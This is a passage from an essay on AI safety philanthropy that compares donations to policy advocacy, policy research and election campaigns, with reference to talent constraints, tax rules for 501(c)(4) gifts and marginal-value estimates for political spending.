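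Raising the alarm without a concrete proposal could also backfire. Richard Ngo, another writer the essay cites, argues that alarm can lead people to race to build AI and found new AI companies, as happened with OpenAI. Advocates can reduce this danger by making specific requests, which someone first has to work out.

### Money or people?

Extra money achieves little if nobody good is available to hire. One commenter on *Stop donating to AI safety research* suggests that funders avoid policy partly because they know few outstanding policy people. Another commenter, with five or six years of lobbying experience in the UK, reports finding only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in most of a year of looking. If a shortage of skilled people were the only constraint, employers should have been competing for this person.

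One job-seeker is weak evidence, but ARI's fast growth also suggests that groups with money can hire staff. The CeSIA essay describes a rapid rise in applications to AI safety training programs, but finds no training route for lobbyists and few jobs carrying out policy work. In the fall of 2025, the Secure AI Project, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and PauseAI US were all seeking funding, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, though most nonprofits usually are.

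People who can found and run a group are probably the scarcest. More money could therefore help ARI hire ten more lobbyists without producing another group like it. A larger budget might even have made the Center for AI Policy's hiring mistakes worse.

The essay recommends at least one advocate per researcher. It cites a count equivalent to 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. To reach the recommended ratio without new hires, about 73 researchers would have to become advocates, and many of them would be bad at it.

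### Why do donors give so little to advocacy?

A small budget doesn't prove that the next dollar is valuable. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that if other donors share someone's goals and know the field, they will already have moved money where it does the most good. A neglected cause might then be one they considered and rejected. It is better to look for causes that are neglected for reasons unrelated to their impact.

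Tax law is one such reason. Under the 2026 federal rules, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity gets no deduction for the first $25,000 (0.5% of income) and saves at most 35% of the rest, so the gift costs about $659,000 after tax. A nondeductible gift of $659,000 to a 501(c)(4) advocacy group costs the same. Advocacy therefore has to achieve about 1.5 times as much per dollar to be the better choice for this donor. If it achieves less, the tax rules can explain why the donor chose the charity, and the choice doesn't imply that advocacy is a bad investment.

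Other reasons for the gap do concern impact, such as a funder's judgment that an advocacy group is badly run or might cause a backlash. Small donors can give where tax rules limit larger funders, but they should find out whether a group lacks money because of those rules or because funders had doubts about the group itself.

Funding growth in 2026 could make the next dollar either less or more valuable. If advocacy keeps its estimated 2.5% share of AI safety giving, its funding will grow from about $13.5 million to $45 million. Against $100 million of opposition, the value of another $1 million would fall from 0.8 points to 0.5 if r is 1. If r is 2, it would rise from 0.3 points to 0.6, because advocates would then have enough money to compete.

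### Advocacy, policy research or elections

The case for advocacy is that governments and companies haven't adopted even the safety measures that experts already know about. The CeSIA essay estimates that 100 to 1,000 people will decide how seriously governments take the risk, and that many of them have never had a conversation about it. Its author believes CeSIA was the first group to give private presentations on loss of control at three major international institutions. The essay also credits one ControlAI employee in Canada with forming a cross-party group of members of Parliament and triggering hearings on superintelligence. If one person can do that, there must be very little existing advocacy in some places. But the author runs a group that does this work, and holding a hearing falls far short of passing a law.

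Policy research is the better choice where nobody yet knows what to ask for. If Congress gives a regulator the power to block unsafe models, someone has to define "unsafe" and design tests that a company can't easily game. California's SB 53 grew out of a report by academics. Research can also produce evidence that persuades people, and the CeSIA author now uses one set of experiments on AI models' misbehavior in every presentation to policymakers. Unlike lobbying, research can reveal that a popular proposal would do harm. But most research never reaches a legislator, and it already gets more staff and money than advocacy does.

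Supporters of election spending argue that, unlike lobbying, it can put a committed sponsor in Congress for years. *Stop donating to AI safety research* cites, without having checked it, an estimate by Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, that gifts to politicians and PACs do roughly five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. According to a comment on *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Eric Neyman, who also recommends political donations, guessed in October 2025 that $85,000 would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point.

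That guess may have been reasonable for the first gifts to a little-known candidate, but it can't have stayed true for long, because at that price the $19 million that pro-safety groups eventually spent would have bought more than 200 points. With $19 million on one side and $8.1 million on the other, the simple contest function implies a price of about $900,000 per point. Early gifts to candidates whom no super PAC has noticed are probably much better than late gifts in a famous race.

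Timing favors advocacy and research for now, because a new Congress takes office in January 2027 and the next regular House elections are not until November 2028. A donor choosing in December 2026 would probably do the most good by funding an advocacy group that has a willing sponsor, a specific bill and a capable leader. If the sponsor's staff can't yet say how a regulator would test a model, the money should go to researchers who can work that out before the bill is written.
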